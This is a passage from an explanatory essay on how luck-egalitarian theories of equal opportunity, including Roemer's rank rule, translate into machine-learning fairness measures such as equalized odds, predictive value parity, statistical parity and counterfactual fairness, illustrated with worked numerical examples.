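- people who saw it and also care, who smoke 5 to 15 because they underestimate the risk

The rank rule puts the first two parts into one type, since neither saw the campaign. The heaviest smokers in that type smoke 20 a day, and the heaviest smokers among those who saw the campaign smoke 15. Because they hold the same rank, the rule counts them as having tried equally hard to stay healthy and requires a policy that gives them equal health risks. So it treats the careless smokers as if they had been unlucky to miss the campaign. The mistake arises because people who saw the campaign happen to be more likely to care about their health, though the campaign did not make them care.

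Roemer could answer that something must have caused the two types to differ, and that a fuller list of circumstances would include it. This works only if people are never responsible for a difference in average effort between their type and another, which is a substantial claim rather than a statistical convention. In 2024 Roemer added a condition that answers part of the objection. He imagines Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, and Jill, a Black woman from a disadvantaged one. Both are at the 60th percentile of income for their types. He counts their efforts as equal even if Jack studied for many more hours, but only if a causal theory explains why Jill's circumstances made studying harder. In the admissions example, the bad schools provide that explanation. There is no such theory for the smokers, so the condition rules out the comparison.

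### When no policy is best at every rank

Two cut-offs were enough to equalize admission at every rank, but most policies are less precise. A change to a tax or a school budget may help the hard-working members of a disadvantaged type and do little for the others, so the best policy for people at the 20th percentile often differs from the best policy for people at the 80th.

Roemer's usual compromise starts by finding, at each rank, the type with the worst result. It then averages these worst results over all the ranks and picks the policy that makes the average as high as possible:

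maximize over φ: ∫₀¹ min over t of v(t, π, φ) dπ

In a footnote he gave two alternatives. One is to work out the best policy for each rank and take the average of those policies. The other reverses the order of the two operations above, so that the planner first averages the results of each type and then looks for the type with the lowest average:

maximize over φ: min over t of ∫₀¹ v(t, π, φ) dπ

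Two invented policies show that the order matters. The figures are incomes in thousands of dollars, and each row of ranks covers half the people in each type.

| | Policy X, type 1 | Policy X, type 2 | Policy Y, type 1 | Policy Y, type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half of ranks | 10 | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| Upper half of ranks | 50 | 32 | 36 | 36 |
| Average of the type | 30 | 30 | 28 | 28 |

Under policy Y, people at the same rank always have the same income, so opportunities are perfectly equal. Roemer's usual formula chooses Y because its worst results average 28, compared with 21 under policy X (10 in the lower half and 32 in the upper half). The reversed formula chooses X because both types average 30 under X and 28 under Y, even though X leaves people in the lower half of type 1 earning only about a third as much as people of the same rank in type 2.

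In 2002 Roemer had no strong preference among the three versions, but noted that one is sometimes easier to compute. Roemer and Trannoy (2014), in a survey also called *Equality of Opportunity*, treat the reversed formula as a separate proposal by the economist Dirk Van de gaer. They point out that the reversed formula agrees with Roemer's when the same type has the worst result at every rank. When different types have the worst result at different ranks, as in policy X, the reversed formula can fail to help the people who are worst off at their own rank.

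A policy can equalize opportunities without asking anyone which type they belong to. In an invented case from Roemer and Trannoy, a quarter of the population is poor and only the poor catch tuberculosis, while both rich and poor get cancer. The health ministry has $3,000 per person. It best equalizes opportunities for a long life by spending $13,027 on each case of tuberculosis and $686 on each case of cancer. To maximize average lifespan, it would spend $10,571 and $1,915 instead. Under the equalizing policy, hospitals treat everyone with the same disease alike, but the ministry's choice of budgets still favours the poor, and the rich live less than a year longer than the poor at the same rank within their group. An admissions office that uses a separate cut-off for each group, by contrast, has to know which group each applicant belongs to.

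### From policies to classifiers

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018), Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues applied these ideas to machine learning in four steps by treating a predictive model as a policy.

Heidari and colleagues begin by splitting each person's features into z and w. A person is not accountable for the features in z, such as race, gender or postcode, but is accountable for those in w, such as job-related education and experience. They assume that stakeholders and experts have already decided which features go where.

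They then define the *effort-based utility* d as what a person ought to receive based on the accountable features alone. In their example of a firm that uses a model to set salaries, d is the salary an employee should get for their education and experience. Nobody can observe d directly, so someone has to choose a formula that estimates it from the features, the true label y and the model.

The *actual utility* a is what the person does receive as a result of the prediction ŷ. Subtracting one from the other gives the person's *advantage*:

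u = a − d

If an employee ought to get 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the model gives them 0.5, their advantage is −0.1. Heidari and colleagues want to equalize advantage because models make mistakes that help some people and harm others. If the true labels matched what people deserve, a perfect model would give everyone an advantage of zero. Since real models are imperfect, fairness requires that equally deserving people have the same chances of gaining or losing from the mistakes.

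What remains is to say who is equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues offer two definitions. The one they call Rawlsian compares people with the same d. For any two groups z and z′, the distribution of advantage must be the same at every level of d:

P(u ≤ k | z, d) = P(u ≤ k | z′, d), for every k

The luck egalitarian definition replaces d with the person's rank π in the distribution of d within their own group:

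P(u ≤ k | z, π) = P(u ≤ k | z′, π), for every k

The Rawlsian version is suitable only if neither the person's circumstances nor the model affects d. The luck egalitarian version allows both to affect d, because ranking people within groups is supposed to remove that influence.

Four job applicants illustrate how the Rawlsian and luck egalitarian definitions differ. Education counts as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice and Bob each have 5 years of education, Anna has 3 and Ben has 7. On the Rawlsian definition, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects because they have the same education. On the luck egalitarian definition, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first within their gender. Anna and Bob, who rank second, should also have equal prospects. Bob may therefore get a worse job than Alice even though they have the same education. This looks arbitrary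 with only two people in each group. The case for it depends on having a reason to think that 5 years took Alice as much effort as 7 took Ben, such as prejudice against girls at school.

### Four measures and what they assume

Heidari and colleagues used these definitions to prove four propositions, each stating that a familiar measure of fairness becomes a kind of equal opportunity for particular values of a and d. One measure not yet discussed, equal accuracy, requires the same average squared error in every group.

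| Measure | What people deserve (d) | What they receive (a) | Definition it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | The true label y | The prediction ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Statistical parity | The same for everyone | The prediction ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | Zero for everyone | The squared error (ŷ − y)² | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | The prediction ŷ | The true label y | Luck egalitarian |

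In the proof for equalized odds, advantage is ŷ − y, and the Rawlsian definition compares people with the same d, which here means the same y. Among people with the same y, advantage varies only with ŷ, so it has the same distribution in both groups exactly when ŷ does, which is the condition for equalized odds. The proofs for statistical parity and equal accuracy are similar, except that everyone has the same d, so the definition compares whole groups.

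The algebra reveals assumptions behind the measures that usually go unstated. A university that adopts equalized odds treats everyone who would finish the degree as equally deserving of a place, and everyone who would not as equally undeserving. In the admissions example, those counted as undeserving include applicants from group A who would fail to finish only because of their schools. Heidari and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, arguing that true labels describe the current state of affairs, which past injustice may have shaped.

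Equal accuracy does worst because it counts an error in either direction as a benefit, so it can't distinguish an employee who gets more than they deserve from one who gets less.

The example given for statistical parity is an invasive medical examination. Everyone deserves the right treatment, so d is the same for all patients. A patient's utility is 1 if they are sick and examined or healthy and not examined, and −1 otherwise. This utility depends on whether the patient is sick, whereas the utility in the proposition depends only on ŷ. If the disease were more common in one group, examining the same share of both groups would mean that healthy people had a painful examination or sick people missed one, so the example supports equal error rates instead of statistical parity.

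Predictive value parity requires the strangest assumptions, because it assumes that people deserve whatever the model predicts. Heidari and colleagues defend this with the law on drunk driving, which punishes drivers for the risk they cause, whether or not they hit someone. To defend the other assumption, that people receive the true label, they imagine an online course with a hard oral exam. A student who fails has to wait a year to retake it. A model predicts from each student's study habits whether they would pass, so that students can decide when to take the exam. Students benefit from passing, not from the prediction itself. If a predicted pass were less reliable for Black students than for Asian students, Black students would more often lose a year by trusting it.

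This is a good argument for predictive value parity, but it assumes that the model gives advice. When a university or a lender uses a model to decide who gets something, the decision itself is the benefit, so ŷ is the natural choice to represent what people receive. The assumption behind the proposition fails in most of the cases that started the debate.

### The impossibility theorem as a moral disagreement

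Equalized odds and predictive value parity cannot both hold when base rates differ, except in extreme cases. Heidari and colleagues interpret this as a contradiction between moral assumptions. Equalized odds assumes that people with the same true label are equally accountable, while predictive value parity assumes that people with the same prediction are. Heidari and colleagues argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given context, so there is often no moral reason to want both measures at once.

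This makes the theorem less alarming, since a decision-maker who can defend one assumption loses nothing by failing the other test. But the two measures differ on more than what people deserve. In the table above, they also define what people receive differently, as the prediction in one case and the true label in the other. Two people could agree about desert and still choose different measures because one was thinking of a model that allocates places and the other of a model that gives advice.

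The argument also doesn't guarantee that either assumption will be acceptable. Bad schools lowered both the scores of group A and their chances of finishing, so a luck egalitarian would reject both the true label and the prediction as measures of what those applicants deserve. Heidari and colleagues allow for this possibility.

### A new measure and the crime experiment

The luck egalitarian definition is hard to satisfy when a model predicts a quantity, such as a salary, because there are then infinitely many ranks at which to equalize. Heidari and colleagues therefore look for a compromise, as Roemer did. Theirs is the reversed formula, which they chose for ease of computation. The fairness of a model is the average utility of whichever group has the lowest average:

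fairness = min over z of (1/n_z) × (sum of u over the people in group z)

where n_z is the number of people in the group. They then train a model to make this as high as possible while keeping its average squared error below a limit ε. A higher ε lets the model give up more accuracy for the sake of the worst-off group. Aiming to raise the minimum, and not at strict equality, avoids the objection that one can achieve equality by making the better-off worse off and helping nobody.

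They tried the method on the public Communities and Crime data set, which describes 1,994 American communities by 101 features, including family income and the number of police officers. They used linear regression to predict the number of violent crimes per person. They rescaled the crime figures to run from 0 to 1 and reversed them, so that a higher y means less crime. One group contained the communities where Black, Hispanic and Asian residents together made up more than half the population, and the other contained the remaining, majority-white communities.

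Nobody knows how much a crime prediction helps or harms a neighbourhood, so Heidari and colleagues invented a formula for each group and said so:

Majority-white neighbourhoods: u = 1 + 0.5ŷy − 0.5ŷ

Other neighbourhoods: u = 1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ − y

The baseline was an earlier method for fair regression. It raises predictions on average, under the same kind of limit on error, which tends to remove differences between the groups in how far the model overestimates or underestimates y. The experiment compared the two methods at different values of ε.

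As ε rose, the baseline quickly reduced the differences in error to zero, but the average utility of the worse-off group was very low. With the new method, both the differences in error and the worse-off group's average utility rose. Heidari and colleagues concluded that enforcing the wrong measure of fairness can have "devastating consequences" for a disadvantaged group.

The new method was almost certain to win this comparison because it maximizes the quantity plotted in the utility graph, and the baseline does not. The result still shows that equalizing errors can conflict with raising the utility of the worst-off. How often they conflict in practice depends on real utilities, which the experiment did not measure.

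The invented formulas also make it unclear which group the method helped. Suppose the model predicts crime perfectly, so that ŷ = y. The utility of a majority-white neighbourhood is then 1 − 0.5y(1 − y), which is never more than 1, while the utility of any other neighbourhood is 1 + y + 3y², which is never less than 1. At y = 0.5, the utilities are 0.875 and 2.25. The majority-white group is therefore the worst off unless the predictions are very inaccurate.

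Oddly, the formula for majority-white neighbourhoods also lowers their utility when the model predicts *less* crime there. It can be rewritten as u = 1 − 0.5ŷ(1 − y), where a higher ŷ means less predicted crime. The baseline pushes ŷ upwards, so it lowers these neighbourhoods' utility. Its poor result therefore follows from the formulas and is not evidence that equalizing errors harms Black, Hispanic or Asian communities.

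### How effort drops out

Roemer's rule exists to give equal results to people who have made equal efforts. The new measure comes from that rule, but it contains no comparison of efforts. The step where they disappear is the averaging over ranks. Everyone in a group has some rank, so averaging over all the ranks includes everyone and gives the ordinary average of the group:

∫₀¹ v(z, π, h) dπ = average utility of group z under model h

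Heidari and colleagues mention as a convenience that their measure does not require anyone to specify d. This also means that the measure cannot show whether effort is rewarded. If the university gives 400 places to each group and a place is worth 1, both groups average 0.4, whether the university admits the top 40% of each group or draws lots. Subtracting d makes no difference, provided the model does not affect d. The limit on error may favour the applicants with the best scores, but only because the university wants accurate predictions.

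Hild and Voorhoeve calculate how much income this can cost people, using the average incomes of American workers in 1999 by race and education. They held people responsible only for their education, and the only policy was to move money between racial groups, with 20 cents lost from every dollar moved. The table shows what the worst-off racial group at each level of education would earn under Roemer's formula and under the reversed one.

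| Education | Roemer's formula | Reversed formula |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | $12,945 | $12,479 |
| High school diploma | $21,882 | $19,549 |
| Some college | $25,990 | $21,680 |
| Associate degree | $30,176 | $28,119 |
| Bachelor's degree or more | $52,268 | $49,316 |

The reversed formula leaves the worst-off poorer at every level. Much of the difference comes from its treatment of the group that Hild and Voorhoeve call "other", which includes Asian Americans. These workers earned less than white workers with the same education, but they had more education, so their average earnings were nearly as high ($30,919 against $31,426). Because the reversed formula uses only averages, it does not account for their lower pay at the same level of education. It would take $650 from each of them, whereas Roemer's would give each of them $3,660.

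Economists have a respectable approach to equal opportunity that ignores individual effort. Fleurbaey and Peragine (2013), in *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Equality of Opportunity*, distinguish two ways of compensating people for their circumstances. The *ex post* approach reduces inequality between people who have made the same effort, as the rank rule does. The *ex ante* approach compares the prospects of each type before anyone knows how hard its members will try. They proved that no ranking of policies can satisfy both the ex post requirement and even a weak version of the ex ante one.

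The choice between the ex ante and ex post approaches can matter far more than how one measures effort. Moramarco (2023), in *Fairness and Gini decomposition*, used data on 2,791 people in Belgium, where the Gini coefficient, a standard index of income inequality from 0 to 1, was 0.26. When Moramarco measured effort by rank within type, which he describes as now standard, 0.227 of the 0.26 counted as unfair under a strong version of the ex ante approach, but only 0.028 under a strong version of the ex post approach. When he measured effort by education and hours of paid work instead, the figures were 0.231 and 0.035.

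So one could defend the new measure as an ex ante standard, though not as an application of the rank rule. It would still be an extreme one, since it gives no weight at all to any group but the worst-off. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, derive an ex ante formula in which this is a matter of degree:

V = −(1/θ) × ln(Σ q × e^(−θU))

Here q is each type's share of the population, U is the average utility of its members, and θ measures how strongly the planner dislikes unequal opportunity. When θ is close to zero, V is close to the average for the whole population. As θ grows without limit, V approaches the average of the worst-off type, which is Heidari and colleagues' measure. The value of θ can change the conclusion. In the United States, people born in the 1960s were much less likely than those born in the 1950s to escape the effects of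 their parents' income, but Wienand and colleagues find no corresponding fall in welfare at a low, still plausible θ.

### Two labels are not two ranks

Heidari and colleagues link only one measure, predictive value parity, to luck egalitarianism, and their proof has a gap. They have to show that people with the same prediction hold the same rank within their groups. Because a person's d is the prediction ŷ, which can only be 0 or 1, they say there are only two possible ranks, one for each prediction. They then replace "people at the same rank" with "people with the same prediction".

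That replacement works only if the model selects the same share of each group. Suppose it selects the top 50% of one group and the top 20% of another. Someone at the 70th percentile of the first group is selected, while someone at the 70th percentile of the second is rejected. The luck egalitarian definition requires these two people to have the same chances of advantage. Predictive value parity doesn't compare them, because it compares selected people only with other selected people, and rejected people only with other rejected people. This mismatch affects everyone between the 50th and 80th percentiles.

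This can change the answer. Suppose that predictive value parity holds, and that in both groups 80% of the selected people and 30% of the rejected people have the good outcome. Advantage here is y − ŷ. People at the 70th percentile of the first group are selected, so their advantage is 0 with a probability of 80% and −1 otherwise. People at the same percentile of the second group are rejected, so their advantage is 1 with a probability of 30% and 0 otherwise. The model satisfies predictive value parity but fails the definition that, according to the proposition, is equivalent to it.

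Different selection rates are not a special case. Let s be the share of a group that the model selects, and let PPV and r be the shares of selected and rejected people who have the good outcome. The group's base rate is then

p = s × PPV + (1 − s) × r

Predictive value parity makes PPV and r the same in both groups, so if the base rates differ, the selection rate s must differ too. In the example, selection rates of 50% and 20% correspond to base rates of 55% and 40%. The proposition therefore fails whenever base rates differ, which is also when the choice between predictive value parity and equalized odds matters.

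One could rescue the proof by treating the prediction itself as the person's rank, whatever share of the group receives it. A "yes" would then represent the same degree of effort in a group where half the people get one as in a group where a fifth do, but Roemer introduced ranks to avoid making that comparison.

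## Translations that leave open what justifies inequality

*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) proposes a principle of fairness that does not use ranks. The earlier framework, which Loi and Heidari had worked on, defined fairness separately for each of two theories of equal opportunity. The new principle works with any theory of what justifies inequality, such as effort, need or contribution, so luck egalitarianism is one option among several.

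### Fair equality of chances

The principle has three parts:

- **J, the justifier**, is whatever makes it just for one person to get more than another.
- **U, the benefit**, is what a person gains or loses from the decision, in whatever terms the chosen theory of justice uses.
- **G, the group**, is a feature that does not justify inequality but affects how people treat one another in many areas of life, such as race or gender.

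A decision rule satisfies fair equality of chances if people with the same J have the same expected benefit, whatever their group:

E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j), for all groups g and g′ and every value j

Loi and colleagues present this as a necessary condition, so a rule that meets it could still be unfair for some other reason. A luck egalitarian can let J stand for whatever people are responsible for. If J were a person's rank within their type, the condition would be the same as Roemer's.

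The admissions example shows how much depends on J. Let U be 1 for a place and 0 for a rejection, and compare the common cut-off of 74 with the separate cut-offs of 64 for group A and 84 for group B:

| What justifies getting a place (J) | Common cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score | Passes | Fails |
| Whether the applicant would finish | Fails | Fails |
| The score the applicant would have had after a good school | Fails | Passes |
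| Nothing, because all applicants have an equal claim | Fails | Passes |

If the applicants in group A had gone to good schools and freely chosen to study less, a luck egalitarian could take the actual score as J and accept the common cut-off. Since they went to bad schools, J for a luck egalitarian is the score in the third row. The rank rule gave the same cut-offs in both cases, and the three statistical measures gave the same figures. Fair equality of chances can distinguish the two cases, but only if someone knows J.

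### Which mistakes are unfair

Predictions are never perfect, so some people will get less than others who deserve just as much. Loi and colleagues call every such result unjust. They call the procedure that produces these results unfair when the results affect some social groups more than others.

Suppose a court convicts innocent people born on odd dates more often than innocent people born on even dates. Each conviction is unjust, but dates of birth don't divide society into groups, so the procedure may still be fair. If the court convicts 30% of innocent Black defendants and 20% of innocent white defendants, the procedure is unfair, even if race isn't the cause, as long as the correlation is stable. By contrast, a lottery is fair to every group, although it gives many people things they don't deserve.

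This is a large departure from luck egalitarianism. An applicant who lost points because her mother was ill for years has suffered brute luck, whether or not the children of ill parents form a recognised group. Loi and colleagues can agree that her rejection is unjust, but under their principle she has no complaint against the procedure. They still hold that inequality needs a justification, but their principle does not protect people against bad luck unrelated to group membership.

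They illustrate group unfairness with an invented exam, adapted from the philosopher Robert Long, in which every paper truly deserves either an A or a B:

| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Papers graded A | 3 | 300 |
| Graded A and deserved it | 2 | 200 |
| Papers graded B | 300 | 3 |
| Graded B and deserved it | 200 | 2 |

In both groups, two-thirds of each kind of grade are correct, so the grader satisfies predictive value parity. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhist students whose papers deserved an A got one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslim students whose papers did. If the quality of the paper is what justifies a grade, this grader is unfair.

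### Two measures from one principle

Equalized odds and predictive value parity both follow from fair equality of chances by substitution, on the same assumptions as in the earlier framework. If the true label justifies inequality (J = Y) and the decision is the benefit (U = D), the result is equalized odds. Swapping the two (J = D and U = Y) gives predictive value parity. The second derivation involves no ranks, so it avoids the gap in Heidari and colleagues' proof. Instead, it assumes outright that people with the same decision have the same claim.

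For equalized odds, Loi and colleagues imagine a city that gives families cash to keep children in school, and suppose that the money should go to every child who would otherwise leave early and to nobody else. J is then whether a child would leave early without the money, and U is the cash. This makes need the justifier, so a child who would leave out of boredom has the same claim as one who would leave to support a sick parent. A luck egalitarian might want to treat the two children differently.

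Loi and colleagues use a stranger example for predictive value parity, in which a company lets amateurs race Formula 1 cars and, after ten hours of driving, advises each of them whether racing is safe enough for them. They assume that survival is the only benefit that counts, and that people who race against advice have a weaker claim to survive than people who race on the company's recommendation. The advice is then J and survival is U, so people who received the same advice must face the same risk of death, whatever their group. The example partly resembles option luck, since a driver who ignores a warning takes a risk knowingly. But Loi and colleagues admit that they chose the moral theory to fit the measure, and that perhaps no plausible theory supports predictive value parity in any real situation.

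Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, defends a more ordinary use of this criterion, in work with Loi that first appeared in 2023. In insurance, it requires that people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims, so an insurer that overcharged one ethnic group relative to its claims would violate it. Baumann and Loi argue that the criterion suits insurance, while statistical parity and equalized odds do not, and they used it to audit products sold in Switzerland.

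An insurer that charged people more for an inherited illness would pass the test, provided that they really did claim more. For Dworkin, inherited disability was the clearest reason to make everyone share the cost. The test therefore approves an inequality that luck egalitarians particularly object to. It ignores where a risk came from and requires only that people with equal claims be treated alike, with their claims measured by the premium.

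Predictive value parity can also have odd effects when the decision itself is the benefit. Baumann derived the most profitable decision rules that give selected people the same success rate in every group, and found that the best rule sometimes selects the lowest scorers from one group. The admissions example shows how, since nobody in group A has more than an 80% chance of finishing. If the university admits people from group A, it can match their success rate only by admitting people from group B who average less than 80%. Because group B as a whole averages 80%, the people it rejects from group B must be stronger, on average, than the people it admits.

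Baumann's thesis also includes a general framework in which the designer of a measure has to choose what counts as a benefit, which groups to compare, what justifies inequality, and what pattern the benefits should follow. The first three choices correspond to U, G and J. The fourth allows patterns other than equality, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible. Someone might want an alternative to equality because, in his simulations of online advertising, enforcing it often leaves no group better off and some worse off when one group is more expensive to reach.

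### Counterfactual fairness

Fair equality of chances compares groups of people, whereas counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares each person with an imagined version of themselves. A prediction about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group.

Write Ŷ(g) for the prediction a person would receive as a member of group g. For someone who is actually in group A and has features x, the condition is

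P(Ŷ(A) = y | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ(B) = y | X = x, G = A), for every y

Both sides describe the same real person, and only the imagined group differs. Checking the condition requires a causal model, which specifies how group membership affects the person's features. Take an applicant from group A with a score of 65:

1. Work backwards from the score to whatever group membership did not cause. In the example, this is talent and study worth 85 points, from which a bad school took 20.
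2. Imagine that the applicant had been in group B and so had gone to a good school.
3. Work forwards again to the new score, which is 85.

The common cut-off of 74 rejects the real applicant but would have admitted the imagined one, so it is not counterfactually fair. The cut-offs of 64 and 84 admit both.

Kusner and colleagues have stressed that this measure is close to luck egalitarianism. Nobody chooses their race or sex, and the measure removes the effects of both on each individual's prediction, including indirect effects through schools. But it removes only the effects of the attributes on a list, so it is at best a limited form of luck egalitarianism. If her mother's illness lowered an applicant's score by 10 points, she would have lost those points in either group, and the measure does not correct for the loss. Adding every unchosen fact to the list would solve this in principle,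 but it would require a causal model of nearly everything that happens to people.

A decision can therefore satisfy the measure and still penalise bad luck. Suppose a law school favours applicants who took a pre-law course. Two local colleges have the same mix of races, but one introduced the course too late for this year's applicants. Changing an applicant's race would not change the decision, but the applicants from that college lose out because of a timetable they did not control.

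Philosophers have also used the example of an internship to argue that a decision can violate counterfactual fairness without being unfair to anyone. The internship requires fluent English and Spanish, and the employer tests applicants' Spanish. The applicants attended a school where every student had to take a language class and could have chosen Spanish. Some Hispanic applicants took another language but speak Spanish at home. If they had not been Hispanic, they might have failed the test, so selecting applicants by their results is not counterfactually fair. The philosophers argue that a luck egalitarian should nevertheless accept it, because the applicants who failed could have taken the Spanish class.

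The case shows that a causal link between ethnicity and a result does not by itself establish unfairness, since the result may also depend on the applicant's choice. It is less convincing as an example of inequality that luck egalitarians must accept. A student who speaks Spanish at home can study French and still qualify for the internship, while a classmate who doesn't must give up French to have the same chance. Their options were unequal before either chose, and this would count against the arrangement under Arneson's comparison of whole decision trees.

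Under fair equality of chances, the disagreement is about what counts as J, the feature that justifies inequality. If J is fluency, the condition holds, because equally fluent applicants have equal chances. If J is the choice of class, it fails, because two students who both chose French have different chances depending on their ethnicity. An employer has an obvious reason to care about fluency, but that reason comes from the job, not from luck egalitarianism.

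### When equal rates are justified

Statistical parity ignores all differences between individuals, so it needs a justification of a different kind. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, looked for one in the history behind people's features. They extended a framework by the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and colleagues to distinguish four stages:

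```
innate potential --> actual abilities --> measurements --> decisions
                 |                    |
            life's bias        measurement bias
```

Life's bias covers everything that makes people with the same potential end up with different abilities, such as bad schools. Measurement bias occurs when a test or a CV makes equally able people appear to differ in ability. People are not responsible for the bias in a test or for the school their parents could afford, so a luck egalitarian has the same reason to correct both biases.

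This suggests a rule of enforcing statistical parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and there is either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias. The admissions example meets these conditions. The word "unjust" is necessary because some influences on ability may be acceptable. Hertweck and colleagues mention the view that parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the practice is more common in some cultures and raises those children's test scores. Many luck egalitarians would disagree, since children do not choose their parents. The rule therefore relies on a theory of justice to determine which inequalities need correcting.

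Hertweck and colleagues argue that their own rule fails in both directions. Their first counterexample is a painful congenital disorder that shortens life. Every group has the same innate risk, but discrimination has forced many mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their children develop it. Treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines. A perfectly accurate test identifies the pregnancies that need treatment.

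Potential is equal and life's bias is unjust, so the rule requires equal rates of treatment. But any departure from the perfect test would either leave a child who has the disorder untreated or give a healthy child migraines. Nobody would gain, and no individual could reasonably ask for a different decision. Luck egalitarians can accept this and still condemn the pollution. An unjust cause doesn't by itself mean that equal rates are the right remedy.

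The second counterexample concerns drones that rescue people from floods. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs, because each has a mild preference for neighbours of its own kind. A drone saves more people in the city, so a model that maximizes the number of lives saved gives city residents ten times the suburban residents' chance of rescue. This housing pattern did not result from injustice. Hertweck and colleagues still think fairness requires more equal rates of rescue, balanced against the number of lives saved, because everyone has an equal need to be rescued.

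They concede that this example is weaker than the first. It is also further from luck egalitarianism, since many people in the suburbs chose to live there. The residents' need for rescue supports equal rates, and would do so even if they had known that drones were less likely to reach them.

Both examples depend on how a decision affects the person who receives it. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, explicitly added this effect to the framework. In their lending example, a loan benefits a borrower who can repay it and harms one who will default. A bank that equalized approval rates by lending to more people who will default would improve its statistical parity score but make those borrowers worse off.

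Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) apply the same framework to generative models, where no applicant receives anything. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, they had six language models each invent a chief executive in the United States 30 times. The share of characters who were women ranged from 77% to 100% across the models. Whether this is too many depends on the standard, because women make up 33.0% of actual American chief executives and 49.8% of the population.

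Zheng and colleagues adapt the diagram of stages to argue against using each group's share of actual chief executives as a default. That share already reflects unequal education, hiring and promotion, so using it requires a separate reason, such as wanting to simulate the real workforce. For general use, they weight every resident of a country equally, so the target is each group's share of the population.

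They then compared 51,840 generated characters with such targets. For race, religion and sexual orientation combined, the models' average distance from the population shares ranged from 0.508 to 0.606 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring the same characters against equal shares for every category instead changed the individual scores by 0.279 to 0.355 on average. Personal responsibility has no role here, since invented characters make no choices. The comparison keeps only the luck egalitarian view that the existing distribution of jobs is not a neutral standard.

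### Measuring departures from a just distribution

In 2024, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argued in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that researchers had misunderstood how group measures relate to theories of justice. Luck egalitarianism and most of its rivals are about what individuals should have. A measure that compares group averages cannot establish whether individuals have it, but it can check whether departures from the just distribution fall more heavily on one group.

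A decision rule can pass either of these tests and fail the other. Suppose every student in a class deserves a B, and a teacher gives a C to everyone in one small group. The grades as a whole are close to just, because most students got what they deserved, but all the mistakes harm the same group. If a bank instead tosses a coin for each loan application, every group has the same chance of a loan, but the result doesn't depend on who should get one.

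On this account, even the right group measure depends on the theory of justice behind it. If justice requires that everyone have enough, the groups should have equal shares of people above the threshold. If it requires helping the worst-off individuals, one should compare the poorest 5% of each group, not the group averages. Hertweck and colleagues use this point to criticise the measure that Heidari and colleagues took from Roemer's work. That measure raises the average of the worst-off group. Suppose that group 1 has 95 people with a benefit of 60 and 5 people with nothing, while everyone in group 2 has 40. The averages are 57 and 40, so the measure directs all help to group 2 and none to the five people with nothing.

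On their account, luck egalitarianism can still be an ideal for individuals, but no group measure expresses it. Satisfying equalized odds or statistical parity is therefore no evidence that a university has neutralized brute luck. If the measure fits the ideal, satisfying it shows at most that the remaining injustice does not fall mainly on one group.

In the admissions example, a luck egalitarian who corrected fully for bad schools would admit the top 400 applicants from each group. By that standard, the common cut-off wrongly rejects 250 people from group A and wrongly admits 250 from group B. Someone who thinks places should go to the highest actual scores would find no mistakes in the same 800 decisions.

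## Whether data can separate choice from circumstance

None of these translations can be used until someone decides which facts about a person count as choice. Heidari and colleagues assume that experts and stakeholders have already decided this, and Loi and colleagues leave it to a theory of justice. The admissions example assumed that bad schools lowered group A's scores by 20 points, but a real university has only its applicants' records. Some philosophers doubt that any records would be enough to separate choice from circumstance, because how hard people try depends partly on their luck.

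### Effort that depends on luck

Suppose that each daily hour of study adds 12 points to a pupil's score at a good school but only 8 at a bad one. Suppose also that h hours a day cost any pupil 2h² in tiredness and lost free time, measured in the same units as the points. A pupil who gains r points per hour does best by choosing the h that maximizes

r × h − 2h²

which is h = r/4. Pupils at the good school therefore study for 3 hours and gain 36 points, while pupils at the bad school study for 2 hours and gain 16. All of them are equally willing to work, since any of them would study for 3 hours at the good school and 2 at the bad one. Their scores are still 20 points apart, as in the admissions example.

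A university that holds pupils responsible for their hours would credit those from the bad school with the 24 points that their 2 hours of study would have earned at the good school. This corrects 8 points of the 20-point gap and treats the other 12 as the pupils' own doing. A university that holds pupils responsible only for their willingness to study would correct all 20. Perfect records of study time would not settle which university is right, because both already accept the same figures.

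The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the same difficulty with four invented people. Talent is luck, and effort seems not to be, but some of the four would have tried harder or less hard if their talents had been different:

| | Talent | Effort | Effort if talent were the opposite | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Low | Low | High | 10 |
| Beatrice | High | High | Low | 30 |
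| Claude | Low | High | High | 20 |
| Dorothy | High | Low | Low | 20 |

One response is to reward actual effort and ignore the fourth column. Beatrice and Claude could then get 22.5 each, and Adam and Dorothy 17.5 each. Adam can object that he and Beatrice differ only in talent. With her talent, he would have worked as hard as she did, and with his, she would have slacked.

The other response is to reward the average of the efforts a person would make with high and with low talent. Claude then does best, Adam and Beatrice come next, and Dorothy does worst. Beatrice can then object that she worked as hard as Claude but gets less because of how she would have behaved with a different level of talent. On many accounts of responsibility, people are responsible only for what they actually did. The encyclopedia concludes that the problem does not refute luck egalitarianism, but that both ways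 of resolving it create further problems.

The second response also relies on a column that no data set contains. Studies like the one by Bakker and colleagues, who compared people whose families moved at different times, can estimate how a different childhood would have changed behaviour on average, but not for a single applicant. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, argue more generally that when a system allocates goods by desert, it is hard to find a reasonable basis for saying what a person deserves if luck cannot be separated from the other factors behind their contribution.

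### The choice of types

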